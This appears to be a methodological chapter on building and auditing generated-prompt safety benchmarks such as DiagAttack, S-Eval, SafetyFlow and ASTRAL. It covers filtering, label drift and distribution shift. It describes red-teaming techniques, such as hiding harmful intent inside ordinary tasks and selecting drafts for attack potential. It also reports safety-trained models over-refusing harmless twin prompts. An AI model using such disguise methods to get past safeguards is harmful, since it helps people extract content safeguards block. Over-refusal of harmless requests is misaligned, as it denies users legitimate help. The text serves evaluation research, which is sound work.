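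For DiagAttack, Li and colleagues paired plain single messages from DiagBase with tasks from EIFBench, a dataset that tests whether models can follow complicated instructions. The DiagBase prompt supplies the harmful intent, and the EIFBench task adds an ordinary setting, such as a piece of writing or a planning exercise, along with its format and rules. The generator merges the two into one prompt, and a reviewing model passes or fails the draft on five criteria. A failed draft goes back to the generator with the reasons, for up to three rounds.

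| Criterion | What the reviewing model checks | How a fake-review draft could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Doing the task would still produce the harmful content | The task asks only for a headline about reviews |
| Task | The ordinary task is still coherent and natural | The reviews turn up in the middle of a staff rota |
| Rules | The task's rules suit the new content | A leftover rule asks for three historical dates |
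| Input | Any attached material belongs to the task | The task refers to a menu, but the attachment is a poem |
| Overall judgement | Disguise and attack potential are high, with no other serious flaw | The request for fake reviews is too conspicuous |

The production run processed 1,811 pairs. In 74 cases a model refused or returned output the software could not read. Of the remaining 1,737 drafts, 991 (57%) passed in the first round, 474 in the second and 101 in the third, while 171 never passed. Filtering and translation then reduced the 1,566 accepted drafts to the 1,088 prompts of DiagAttack.

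The loop has an advantage over just asking for disguised prompts, because it checks the intent every time and lets the generator repair it. One first draft needed repair because it would have led a model to write only a title, with none of the content the base prompt had asked for. Without a reviewer, the pipeline would have kept that draft as a harmful prompt, and every model that wrote the title would have been judged safe or unsafe without good evidence.

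However, the reviewer compares each draft with its base prompt and assumes the base prompt is harmful. In one worked example from Li and colleagues, the base prompt is a question about what people can eat or drink, besides drugs and milk tea, to feel happy. At least in translation, chocolate and coffee would be a fair answer. The reviewer rejected the first rewriting because it wouldn't elicit the list and accepted a second one that would, without checking whether the list was harmful. It is also unclear whether the reviewer is independent of the writer, since the only model named for writing prompts is DeepSeek-V3.2. If the same model reviewed the drafts under different instructions, it may have missed the errors it tends to make as a writer.

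DiagAttack may also contain fewer distinct intents than prompts. Single messages outnumber conversations 7 to 3 across the benchmark's 3,489 prompts. If all the conversations are in DiagBase, only about 1,350 of its prompts are single messages, and some of those already contain jailbreak templates. Some base prompts therefore probably appear in more than one of the 1,811 pairs.

The last criterion, "attack potential", has the largest effect on what the scores mean. The first four concern whether a draft is a faithful and sensible prompt, but this one concerns whether it is likely to succeed as an attack. DiagAttack is therefore a selection of promising attacks rather than a sample of all the ways an intent can be embedded in an ordinary task.

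### Other starting points

Many pipelines, like DiagSafe, begin with a *taxonomy*, an ordered list of harms. In *S-EVAL*, a project of Zhejiang University and Alibaba, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) listed 102 risks and fine-tuned Qwen-14B-Chat, an open model, to generate prompts for them. They trained it on prompts that content-review professionals had written or collected. The generator can write from the definition of a risk, from web material about it, or by rewording an existing prompt. A developer can cover a new risk by adding its definition. The benchmark has 220,000 prompts, but 200,000 of them are the other 20,000 put through ten known jailbreak methods, so it contains at most 20,000 different requests.

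A taxonomy gives even coverage but little detail about each harm. *SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a pipeline from the company Enkrypt AI, added detail by generating texts on each topic before writing questions. One model split 32 categories of harm into about 300 narrow topics, and another wrote blog posts, articles and book summaries on them. The generator then extracted 51,000 questions from these texts. An article about fake reviews would mention buying old accounts and spreading out the posting dates, so the generator would produce questions about those steps even though no label names them. The details still come from a language model, so they may differ from what offenders do.

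The paper reports a 100% attack success rate for GPT-4o across the categories, but a category counts as a success if a single prompt in it works. The 51,000 prompts are spread over 32 categories, or about 1,600 per category. If each prompt had just a 0.2% chance of working, independently of the others, a given category would have at least one success about 96% of the time. The 100% rate therefore shows that GPT-4o has some weakness in every category, but it is compatible with a very low rate of unsafe responses.

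Other pipelines start from existing texts. For *SafetyFlow*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) gathered two million harmful texts, 47.6% from older datasets, 30.9% written by language models and 21.5% from websites. Seven *agents* (language models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) then cleaned, sorted, supplemented, reworded, deduplicated and filtered the texts, and adjusted the test's difficulty. This took 94 hours and left 23,446 prompts. Zhu and colleagues estimate that comparable benchmarks take more than a month.

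The speed makes it practical to replace a benchmark that models have learned to pass, but nobody reads the prompts during the process. People also still made decisions that affected the result. On its own, the deduplication agent usually set the similarity threshold for duplicates at 0.9, and the researchers lowered it to 0.75. The pipeline also reuses previously generated prompts. S-Eval is among its sources, although Zhu and colleagues found more than half of S-Eval redundant when they removed similar prompts across four benchmarks.

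*Retrieval-assisted generation* addresses outdated material by looking up relevant texts and adding them to the generator's instructions. In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) point out that BeaverTails, a large safety dataset, mentions fentanyl only once in 839 entries about drugs, even though it is the leading cause of drug deaths. Their generator, GPT-3.5, received 20 stored examples for each of 14 categories of harm, samples of the required style, and search results from recent news. It wrote three prompts for every combination of the 14 categories, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, 1,260 in total. Every style occurs equally often in every category, so a tester can compare styles without confusing them with topics.

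The news search made little difference overall. The counts for the seven target models add up to 1,180 unsafe answers to the prompts written with it and 1,121 to those written without it, out of 8,820 each time. (The paper gives the first total as 1,126, which is the sum without Llama 2.) With the search, the number rose from 21 to 54 for Llama 2, from 56 to 71 for Llama 3 and from 275 to 315 for Vicuna, but fell from 368 to 340 for Mistral. Ugarte and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 and Vicuna, both released in 2023, had no training on recent events. A test of current drug slang still has to include that slang, even if it doesn't raise the unsafe rate. A more serious limitation is that the stored examples were prompts on which GPT-3.5 had already failed. GPT-3.5 also wrote the new prompts, was one of the targets and judged all the answers, so its peculiarities could affect every stage.

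Machine translation is the easiest kind of transposition. SafetyFlow translates its prompts into eight languages, and DiagAttack also went through a translation step. A good translation keeps the intent fixed, so a model's refusals can be compared across languages on the same requests, whereas prompts written directly in each language may also differ in content. But a translation also keeps the original's circumstances. A Korean version of the owner's message might name a review site that Koreans don't use, in phrasing that no Korean restaurant owner would choose. A model's response to it would be much better evidence of how the model treats Korean text than of how it treats Korean users.

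### Filters that favour difficult prompts

DiagSafe's reviewer estimates a draft's attack potential by reading it. S-Eval and SafetyFlow instead measure difficulty by sending the drafts to a group of models and looking at the answers. S-Eval has a judge rate its confidence that each answer is safe, and keeps a draft only if the average rating is below 0.95. SafetyFlow removes every draft that none of its models failed on.

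Such filters are practical because a prompt that every model refuses costs money to run and doesn't help to rank the models. In SafetyFlow, leaving out the filter tripled the benchmark to 69,436 prompts and shrank the gap between the safest and least safe model to 12.7 percentage points. Leaving out any other single stage gave a gap between 27.6 and 32.0 points, so the filter matters more than any other stage for telling models apart.

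For estimating how often a model fails, the same filter causes a bias. Let a(x) be 1 if the filter keeps draft x and 0 if it removes it. With u(x) and U defined as before, the unsafe rate among the kept drafts is

U_kept = E[u(X) a(X)] / E[a(X)] = U + Cov(u, a) / E[a(X)]

The covariance Cov(u, a) is positive when the filter tends to keep drafts on which the target model fails. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 drafts about fake reviews and the model fails on 150 of them. If the filter keeps 400 drafts, including 120 of those 150, the unsafe rate rises from 15% to 30% even though neither the model nor the generator has changed.

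The bias is larger for models used in the filter. If the filter keeps a draft only when at least one of its m models fails, the average unsafe rate of those models on the kept drafts is at least 1/m, or 20% for five models, no matter how rarely they failed before filtering. A second run would give a somewhat different rate because answers vary, but the filter models would still be at a disadvantage against models that were not used in it.

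Yuan and colleagues describe their filter as a way to remove harmless prompts, but it cannot distinguish a harmless prompt from a harmful one that models reliably refuse. An open request for fake reviews would be removed if all the models refused it. This weakens their argument that the lower safety scores on S-Eval are evidence that it reflects safety better than older sets. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, answered 97.5% of the English AdvBench prompts safely but only 60.0% of S-Eval's. Some of that difference must come from the filter, which removed the prompts that models answered most safely.

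It is harder to determine how much selecting for attack potential raises the scores on DiagAttack. The formula still applies, but the covariance depends on how well the reviewer's opinion predicts real failures, and a language model may predict them poorly. To find out, Li and colleagues would have to run the target models on the rejected drafts too. Developers who filter for difficulty can make their scores much easier to interpret by also testing a random sample of unfiltered drafts and reporting both rates. The filtered set is better for finding weaknesses, while the unfiltered sample is closer to what the generator would write for any new intent.

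### Generators that refuse or soften

A generator can also select the prompts itself, because most capable models have had safety training and a request to write a harmful prompt looks much like a request for harm. To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues gave three generators the same instructions, asked each for 1,000 prompts about crime and illegal activities, and applied the same filter to the results. They then ran five target models on the usable prompts.

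| Generator | Requests refused | Usable prompts per 100 requests | Average unsafe rate of five target models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 12.3 | 25% |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 0% | 19.0 | 28% |
| Qwen-14B-Chat after special training | 0% | 82.8 | 37% |

GPT-4 refused four out of five requests. About 60% of the prompts it wrote were usable, three times the share for the untrained Qwen model. Qwen never refused, but 81% of its prompts failed the filter because they resembled others or because the filter models answered them safely. Refusal rate alone would therefore have made Qwen look like the ideal generator. Special training raised Qwen's yield from 19.0 to 82.8 usable prompts per 100 and also produced prompts that target models handled worse. The training both removed refusals and taught the model what such prompts look like, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The models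 date from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-4's 80% refusal rate doesn't show how often a current model would refuse.

A prompt set that has lost its worst items can make a target model look better or worse than it is. Suppose a developer requests 100 prompts about mild harms and 100 about severe ones, and the generator refuses 10 of the mild requests and 80 of the severe. The test then has 90 mild prompts and 20 severe ones. If the target model fails on 10% of mild and 30% of severe prompts, the overall unsafe rate is 13.6% instead of the intended 20%. If those failure rates are reversed because the model's developer concentrated on severe harms, the overall rate is 26.4%. Calculating the rate for each group and then averaging the two gives 20% in both cases, provided that the refusals within each group were random. They probably weren't, since a generator is also likely to refuse the worst requests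 within each group.

DiagAttack lost 74 of 1,811 pairs (4%) to refusals and unreadable output. Each label has only about 22 pairs on average, so losing 74 could remove every pair from three labels if the losses were concentrated there. Developers should therefore report refusals for each category and keep the intent records of refused requests, so that a person or another model can write the missing prompts.

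One solution is to use an *uncensored* model, which has had most of its safety training removed. SafetyFlow and SAGE-RT do this. Uncensored models still sometimes refuse, and Kumar and colleagues rejected two because the models declined many of the tasks. The ones used in SafetyFlow and SAGE-RT are also fairly small, so they may write less varied or less convincing prompts than the leading models would.

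Softening is harder to notice than refusal because the generator still returns a prompt. Ugarte and colleagues print eleven prompts to illustrate their generator's styles and persuasion techniques. The generator had been instructed to write unsafe prompts, but about half of these read as harmless. One asks how communities can prevent cruelty to animals, and another asks how to discipline a child without physical or emotional abuse. The eleven prompts are illustrations, not a random sample, so they don't establish how common the problem is. If a developer asked the same generator for prompts about writing fake reviews, it might well produce one about encouraging diners to leave honest reviews. A helpful answer to such a question is harmless, and counting it as a success would inflate the tested model's safety score.

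### Matched pairs by minimal edits

A generator is far less likely to refuse when its task is to make a harmful prompt harmless. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used this to build MM-SafetyBench++, a benchmark for models that process text and images, in *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory*. They had GPT-5 reverse the intent of each harmful query in an older benchmark with as few changes as possible. For example, a question about evading taxes undetected becomes a question about reducing them through legal tax planning. The harmful queries cover six kinds of harm, such as fraud and malware. Every query, harmful or harmless, also comes with a generated image of the situation it describes.

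Matched pairs show whether a model distinguishes the two intents, which neither half can show alone. Zhang and colleagues combine the share r of harmful queries that a model refuses with the share s of harmless twins that it answers:

2rs / (r + s)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, so it is close to zero if either share is. Two versions of the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B with additional safety training refused every harmful query but answered fewer than 5% of the twins in each category. In the illegal activity category, both answered 3.1% of the twins, for a combined score of 6%. An ordinary average would have given them 52%. A benchmark with only harmful queries would have ranked both versions first.

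Most of the other models, including the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered more than 95% of the harmless twins in every category, so the twins reveal crude over-refusal but can hardly separate these models from one another. The tax example suggests why the twins were too easy. The edit removed the phrase about not getting caught and added the word "legal", so a model could tell the two queries apart by their vocabulary without considering what the user wants. If the other edits are similar, a high combined score is weaker evidence of understanding intent than the design implies.

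More difficult twins would keep the alarming words and change only the circumstances, as with the owner who wants to check a page layout. Developers could also build twins for transposed prompts by inserting a harmful item into a long task, then a harmless item into the same task. People need to check each of these pairs carefully, because a generator is more likely to mislabel prompts that are very similar.

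## Checking that the generated prompt still carries its label

A generated prompt normally inherits its label from its source prompt. If the source prompt is labeled "harmful, fraud", the developer gives the same label to every version the generator writes from it, assuming the generator kept the intent. Only someone who reads the finished prompt can tell whether it did, and a developer who generates tens of thousands of prompts will read few of them, so some labels will be wrong.

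### How a label goes wrong

A generator can lose the intent, weaken it, strengthen it or move it to another category of harm. The table gives an example of each for the restaurant owner who wants reviews by invented customers.

| Change | What the generated prompt asks for | Consequence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | An article on why review sites delete invented reviews | "Harmful" is wrong, since a good answer harms nobody |
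| Weakened | A list of phrases that are common in enthusiastic reviews | "Harmful" is doubtful, and readers may disagree about it |
| Strengthened | Ten invented reviews, and ten more accusing the restaurant next door of food poisoning | "Harmful" is right, but the request is worse than the source |
| Moved | A message posing as the review site to get a rival's password | "Harmful" is right, but the category is wrong |

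A generated prompt can fall just outside its labeled category. *NodeSyn* (2026) reports a human review of generated queries in which 2% of the self-harm queries were about mental health in general. A model that answers those queries well will look slightly better at handling self-harm than it is.

Strengthening is easy to overlook because the label "harmful" still fits the prompt, or fits it better than it fit the source. This happened to the question about food, drink and happiness that Li and colleagues present as a successful rewrite. The accepted version also mentions excitement and euphoria, and it asks for at least five substances, including how to take each one and how it works. These details suit a question about psychoactive substances much better than one about chocolate. Some of them came from the reviewing model's feedback that the first draft would not elicit ways to take the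 substances, although the original question had not asked how to take anything.

Other parts of the pipeline could also make a prompt more harmful than its source. For knowledge questions, the generator is instructed to make a task more direct if a summary would be too indirect to elicit harmful content. None of the reviewer's five criteria excludes a draft that asks for more than its source. In the only other worked example, the source prompt asks the model to play a prejudiced relative, and the final version requires it to reproduce her insults in full. Two chosen examples can't establish how often this happens. Li and colleagues found that every model's unsafe rate was 1.9 to 8.4 times as high on DiagAttack as on DiagBase, and they attribute the increase to wrapping the same harmful intents in ordinary tasks. If the wrapping also made some of the intents more harmful, part of the increase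 comes from that change rather than from the disguise.

### How often rewording loses the intent

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured how often harmful requests keep their intent when reworded. They made four new versions of each of 370 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. The first was a paraphrase, produced by machine-translating the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back into English. The second was a Chinese translation. The third, a mixed-language version, kept the English sentence but replaced its noun phrases with Chinese ones. For the fourth, an indirect framing, the language model DeepSeek-V3 turned the request into an indirect or hypothetical question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each version with its original and judged whether it had kept the intent.

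By this measure, the intent survived in 91.9% of the paraphrases (about 30 of 370 lost it), 93.8% of the translations (about 23 lost it), 94.1% of the mixed-language versions (about 22) and 82.4% of the indirect framings (about 65). Zhou and colleagues chose machine translation for the first three versions because it never refuses, yet 6% to 8% of those prompts lost their intent. A generator that never refuses can therefore still produce prompts that no longer match their labels.

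Indirect framing was the only version that a language model wrote and the only one that required restructuring the request, so the study can't separate these two explanations for the higher loss. Zhou and colleagues observe that the restructuring sometimes softened a request into an abstract question. Most of the pipelines in the previous section also have a language model restructure the request, so a developer who uses one without checking the results should expect losses closer to 18% than to 6%.

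All four percentages come from ratings by a single model, Claude. A person checked its ratings of 185 answers, but nobody checked its ratings of intent, and Zhou and colleagues call the 82.4% approximate. They also point out that because Claude rated both the intent and the answers, the two sets of ratings are less independent than they should be. For example, a model that misclassifies an abstract question as a harmful request may also misclassify a general answer as harmful help.

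The result also depends on the judge's instructions. Ferrao and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B to judge intent descriptions. In pilot runs, a strict instruction made the model require almost the same words and reject correct paraphrases, so the researchers rewrote it to ask about the underlying goal. A similar change could move the 82.4% by several points even if the prompts stayed the same. Even with the final instruction, the model and a domain expert gave the same verdict of good, decent or bad match in only 64 of 100 cases. A report of a preservation rate from a model judge should therefore include the exact question the judge answered and a sample that people have also rated.

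*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) describes a check that takes less work. The researchers had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and OpenAI's moderation classifier still flagged 184 of the rewrites (92%). This rate is similar to those for paraphrase and translation, but it doesn't measure the same thing. The classifier will still flag a rewrite that attacks a different group of people, even though the intent has changed. It can also fail to flag a faithful rewrite, because the researchers chose posts that it had flagged, and some of those were presumably only just above its threshold.

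### What lost intents do to the unsafe rate

Let q be the share of generated prompts that lost their harmful intent, u the unsafe rate on the intact prompts and b the unsafe rate on the broken ones. The measured unsafe rate is then

m = (1 − q)u + qb

and it differs from u by −q(u − b). Suppose that u is 20%, that b is zero and that q is 17.6%, as for the indirect framings. Then m is 0.824 × 20%, or about 16.5%. The model appears 3.5 percentage points safer than it is, purely because some of the prompts labelled harmful are harmless.

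The value of b depends on what the judge counts as unsafe. Zhou and colleagues gave their judge the original harmful request along with each answer and asked whether the answer advanced that request, so b should be close to zero. A judge that counts every answer except a refusal as unsafe would bring b close to 100%, since models answer most harmless questions. With the same u and q, m would be about 34%, and the broken prompts would make the model look much worse instead of slightly better. A later section covers the additional errors that come from misjudging answers.

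Strengthened prompts add another term. If a share s of the prompts became more harmful and the model's unsafe rate on those is c, then

m = (1 − q − s)u + qb + sc

If s is 10%, c is 60% and the other values are the same as in the first example, m is 20.5%. That is almost exactly the rate on the intact prompts, even though more than a quarter of the prompts no longer match their source. A plausible value of m is therefore not evidence that the labels are right.

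Comparisons between prompt types are less reliable when q differs between them. The next table assumes a model that gives unsafe answers to 20% of intact prompts in every version and to none of the broken ones. The preservation rates come from Zhou and colleagues, and the last column is calculated.

| Version | Intent preserved | Measured unsafe rate if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 20.0% |
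| Paraphrase | 91.9% | 18.4% |
| Translation | 93.8% | 18.8% |
| Mixed language | 94.1% | 18.8% |
| Indirect framing | 82.4% | 16.5% |

A developer who saw only the last column might conclude that models resist indirect questions better than mixed language. The measured order can even be the reverse of the true order. If the true rates were 22% for indirect framing and 20% for mixed language, the measured rates would be 18.1% and 18.8%. Comparisons between models are safer when every model gets the same prompts and b is zero, because all the rates then shrink by the same factor, which preserves their order.

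The formula also helps to judge whether lost intents could explain a result. In the study, DeepSeek-V3's unsafe rate fell from 18.9% on the original requests to 6.8% on the indirect framings. Losing the intent in 17.6% of the prompts would lower the rate only to about 15.6%. Something else therefore accounts for most of the drop, unless the losses fell mostly on requests that this model tends to answer.

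Zhou and colleagues checked whether prompts that had lost their intent affected their results by leaving them out. Their main measure was the share of requests for which at least one version got an unsafe answer. This share fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. They conclude that lost intents did not produce their result, and the numbers support that. However, leaving prompts out cannot raise this measure, so the check cannot show whether the 65 indirect framings that lost their intent would have drawn more unsafe answers had they kept it.

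Leaving broken prompts out of an ordinary unsafe rate can also skew it, because the remaining intents may be milder. It is better to rewrite the broken prompts and check them again. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) did this with reworded safety policies. Three people all had to agree that a rewording preserved six aspects of the policy's meaning, including its scope, its exceptions and how strongly it forbids something. Of the rewordings meant to keep the meaning, 97% passed the first time, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed. Policies are probably easier to reword faithfully than harmful requests, since the generator is less likely to soften them.

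### DiagSafe's human audit

Li and colleagues had safety experts check a sample of 336 finished DiagSafe prompts, four for each of the 84 labels. The experts accepted 324 of them (96.4%, 95% Wilson interval 93.9% to 97.9%). If the sample represents the whole benchmark, between about 70 and 210 of its 3,489 prompts would fail the same review.

The audit is good evidence that most of the prompts relate to a real harm, but much weaker evidence about any single label. If a quarter of the prompts under one label were bad, a sample of four would contain no bad ones 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

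Li and colleagues divided the sample by label and give a single acceptance rate for DiagBase and DiagAttack together, so the error rate for the transposed prompts in DiagAttack is unknown. DiagAttack makes up 31% of the benchmark, so a sample in that proportion would include about 105 of its prompts. If all 12 rejected prompts were among them, the error rate for transposed prompts would be 11%, and if none were, it would be zero. The comparison between the two subsets depends on where in that range the rate falls, which can't be determined from the combined figure.

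The standard for acceptance was lenient. The experts saw each prompt next to the specification of its label and rated it harmful, potentially harmful or benign. "Potentially harmful" prompts counted as acceptable, and these were requests that a model could partly answer safely but that might also lead to prohibited content. The question about food, drink and happiness might well fit that category. Because the experts knew which harm to look for, they may also have found it more readily than a reader who had not seen the label.

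The experts did not compare the prompts with their sources either, so a strengthened prompt would pass, as would one whose original intent had been replaced by another harm under the same label. The 96.4% is therefore the share of prompts that fit their label, whether or not they preserve the original intent. The 82.4% for indirect framing comes from a different test, so the higher figure does not show that DiagSafe's generator did better.

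### How to audit the prompts

An audit has to check both whether each prompt is harmful and whether it still asks for what the source asked for. The procedure below combines features of several existing audits with a few additions that address their weaknesses.

The sample should be large enough for each type of prompt separately. If about 10% of the prompts of a type are broken, a random sample of 140 is enough to estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points, and about 385 are needed to estimate it to within 3. A benchmark with plain, translated, indirect and transposed prompts needs four such samples.

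The raters should not know the label, the generator or the type of prompt they are reading. One rater reads only the generated prompt and another reads only the source prompt. Each fills in the same record that the extraction step used, and someone then compares the two records field by field. Using separate raters is slower, but a person who has just read "ten reviews by invented customers" is likely to find invented customers in a rewrite that only mentions enthusiastic reviews.

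Each rater also marks how harmful the prompt is. The AIMS annotators had four options (completely safe, uncertain but safe, uncertain but harmful, completely harmful), which preserve more information than a choice between safe and harmful. They first rated 30 practice prompts together to agree on how to use the scale. Ferrao and colleagues then divided the prompts into six bands by a classifier's estimate of how likely each prompt was to be harmful, and gave each annotator one band. This makes it hard to tell whether a high number of harmful ratings came from a strict annotator or from a band with more harmful prompts. Assigning prompts to raters at random avoids this problem.

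Raters should be able to mark a prompt as ambiguous, and the final report should keep that category. Suppose they find 118 of 140 indirect prompts intact, 12 broken and 10 ambiguous. Then q is 8.6% if the ambiguous prompts count as intact and 15.7% if they count as broken. If the measured unsafe rate is 16.5% and b is zero, the corrected rate lies between 18.0% and 19.6%. That range is narrow enough for most purposes, and reporting it is more honest than reporting either end alone.

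At least two people should rate every prompt, so that the developer can calculate their agreement beyond chance. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of prompts on which they agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each rater kept the same overall proportions but assigned the labels at random. If two raters each accept 95 of 100 prompts and agree on 94, their raw agreement looks excellent. But pₑ is already 90.5%, so κ is only 0.37. They agree on most of the good prompts and on few of the bad ones, which are the ones an audit is supposed to find. On AIMS's sample for checking intent descriptions, κ was 0.60 between the two people and 0.48 between the model and the expert.

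*Membrane* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, reports an audit of 320 prompts generated as harmless counterparts to HarmBench prompts. Three people independently rated 100 of them. No prompt was judged harmful by a majority, and 97 were judged harmful by nobody. Two language models then rated all 320, and the one that agreed with the human majority more often did so on 99% of the 100 shared prompts. However, a program that called every prompt harmless without reading it would have agreed on all 100. Because the sample contained no harmful prompts, it couldn't show whether the models would catch one. Developers can avoid this problem by adding some deliberately mislabelled prompts to the sample and reporting how many of them the raters and the models find.

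The raters in *Membrane* also answered separate questions about whether helping would cause real harm and whether the prompt looked harmful. The labels were apparently right, but the prompts averaged only 1.23 for looking harmful on a scale from 1 to 5. Few models would refuse such plainly innocent prompts, so they are a weak test of over-refusal, a problem that a single question about harm would not have revealed.

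The last step is to keep each rater's rating as well as the majority label. If two of three raters call a prompt harmful, a majority vote gives it the same label as a prompt all three called harmful, although a third of careful readers may find it acceptable for a model to answer. If the developer publishes every rating, others can calculate the unsafe rate with and without the disputed prompts. If the two rates differ a lot, the score depends on where one draws the line between harmful and harmless.

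These checks take little time compared with building a benchmark. If two people each rate 140 source prompts and four generated versions of each, each person rates 700 prompts. At the AIMS annotators' median of 57 seconds per prompt, this takes about 22 hours of combined work. The real time would be longer, since some prompts take several minutes and someone has to compare the records.

### Automatic filters that reject almost nothing

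Many developers rely on a classifier to check the labels. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues built FakeHarm, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, to train models not to over-refuse. Their paper, *Safety for Whom?*, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name for assistants that process sound and images. A generator wrote 12,175 prompts of 18 types, such as figures of speech, words with two meanings and questions about historical violence. The prompts then went through two automatic checks.

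In the first check, WildGuard, the safety classifier published with WildGuardMix, removed 157 prompts (1.3%) that it classified as harmful. In the second, Qwen3-8B, the model to be trained, answered the remaining prompts, and a prompt stayed in only if WildGuard classified the answer as not a refusal. This removed another 63 prompts (0.5%) and left 11,955.

The low numbers show that the generator rarely wrote anything WildGuard classifies as harmful, but they don't measure how many labels were wrong. If 5% of the prompts were really harmful and WildGuard caught a quarter of those, it would reject about 1.3%. It would also reject about 1.3% if none were harmful and it wrongly flagged one prompt in 77. A developer can't tell these cases apart without knowing WildGuard's error rates on this kind of prompt.

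Ferrao and colleagues provide some evidence on those error rates. They measured an F1 of 0.945 for WildGuard on XSTest, a collection that includes harmless prompts with alarming words. This was the second-highest score among the models they tested. XSTest's harmless prompts are much like those in FakeHarm, so the first check was probably better than the pessimistic example suggests. The classifier's F1 was only 0.652 on real conversations from ToxicChat, so a developer who applied it to prompts in the style of real users would have far less reason to trust a low rejection rate.

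False alarms are a particular problem for a set like this. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another classifier, reports that words such as "punish" triggered false alarms when used figuratively. If WildGuard makes similar mistakes, some of the 157 rejected prompts were harmless ones with especially alarming wording, which are the most useful for teaching a model not to over-refuse. *GLiGuard* also attributes a substantial share of its classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or wrong labels in the test sets. That share is uncertain because the developers were judging their own system and looked at only some of its errors. Still, a disagreement between a filter and a label is a reason to read the prompt before deciding which is wrong.

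The second check provides almost no evidence that a prompt is harmless, because Qwen3-8B also answered most harmful prompts. Before its safety training, it refused only 9.5% of the harmful political prompts in the same study. The check makes sense for training data, which needs a helpful answer for every prompt. It would damage a test of over-refusal by removing every harmless prompt that the model wrongly refused.

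Rejection rates are more useful when a developer compares them across prompt types. WildGuard rejected 0.8% of the prompts with double meanings, 3.5% of the political metaphors and 6.3% of the questions about statistics, though the last figure represents only 5 of 80 prompts. It rejected none of the 580 prompts in seven other types. These differences can help a developer choose which prompts to read first, though a high rate may reflect the classifier's sensitivity to a topic as much as bad prompts.

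People could read all 157 rejected prompts and a random sample of 100 accepted ones in about four hours at the AIMS pace. Reading the rejected prompts would show how many good ones the filter threw away. If all 100 accepted prompts proved harmless, the share of harmful ones in the set would probably be below 4%, a limit that can't be inferred from the filter's rejection rate.

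## Comparing generated prompts with real ones

Generated prompts can give a misleading unsafe rate when they differ from the requests a model receives in use, even if every label is correct. This difference, called *distribution shift*, can be in the mix of topics, the wording within a topic, or the relation between a request and the harm that follows from it.

### Three kinds of shift

Suppose a developer sorts harmful requests into types, such as open and disguised ones. If wₜ is the share of requests that belong to type t, and uₜ is the unsafe rate on that type, the overall unsafe rate is

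U = Σ wₜuₜ

A different mix of topics changes the shares wₜ. For example, ASTRAL's generator produced the same number of prompts for each of its 14 categories, so a harm that users rarely ask about counts as much as a common one.

Wording within a topic changes the rates uₜ. A generator might request fake reviews in a tidy paragraph that explains the purpose and format, while a restaurant owner might type "10 good reviews for my place, all different names". A model may refuse one and answer the other, even though the intent is the same.

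Whether answering a prompt causes harm can depend on who sends it. A test author might write "Write ten sample reviews of a restaurant" with a dishonest owner in mind and treat the request as harmful. But if most people who send it are web designers who need placeholder text, most answers harm nobody. An unsafe rate that counts every answer as a failure then overstates the harm in deployment, even if the test prompts closely match real ones in topic and wording.

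### Looking for a difference

Evaluators should compare generated prompts with real harmful requests of the same type. Comparing them with all traffic would mainly show that most people ask for nothing harmful. The right comparison is often difficult because logs contain few harmful requests.

Length and vocabulary are the easiest properties to check. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the disguised harmful prompts it took from WildJailbreak, which language models wrote by adding jailbreak tactics to plain requests, average about 142 tokens. The plain requests in HarmBench average about 18. The disguised prompts are about eight times as long, which could affect a model's answers apart from any disguise. Neither set is a log of real use, so the figures don't show which is closer in length to real prompts. To compare vocabulary, a developer can list the words and phrases that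 are much more frequent in one set, such as a polite opening that the generator uses in every prompt.

To find what the generated set lacks, the developer matches each real prompt to the most similar generated one, using embeddings (numerical representations of text). Real prompts with no close match suggest types of request that the generator missed. The same search in the other direction finds generated prompts unlike anything in the log of real prompts. Some of these will be artificial, but others may be plausible requests that the log doesn't contain.

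Other measures summarise the distance between two whole sets of prompts. MAUVE groups the embeddings of both sets into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in each set, giving a score from near 0 for very different sets to near 1 for very similar ones. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the sets share. Perplexity measures how badly a language model trained on one set predicts the text of the other. These measures capture differences in topic and wording together, so a developer who wants to separate the two has to apply them within each topic. None of them can detect whether the same requests are harmful more often in one set than in the other, because the texts may be identical. To find that out, people have to read real requests in their conversations and judge how many were harmful.

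A *classifier test* looks for any difference that a model can learn. The developer mixes equal numbers of generated and real prompts, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. Guessing gives 50%. Let a be the accuracy of the best possible classifier. For a fixed target model and judge, the unsafe rates on the two distributions then satisfy

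|U_generated − U_real| ≤ 2a − 1

If even the best classifier reached only 55% accuracy, the two rates could differ by at most 10 percentage points. At 95% accuracy they could differ by up to 90 points, so the limit rules out almost no possible differences.

High classifier accuracy therefore proves that the sets differ, but not that the difference affects the score. If the generator ends every prompt with a full stop and owners rarely do, a classifier can separate the two sets almost perfectly, but a target model whose responses don't depend on punctuation will have the same unsafe rate on both. Low accuracy is less reassuring than the formula suggests, because the limit applies to the best possible classifier, and the one the developer trained may be worse.

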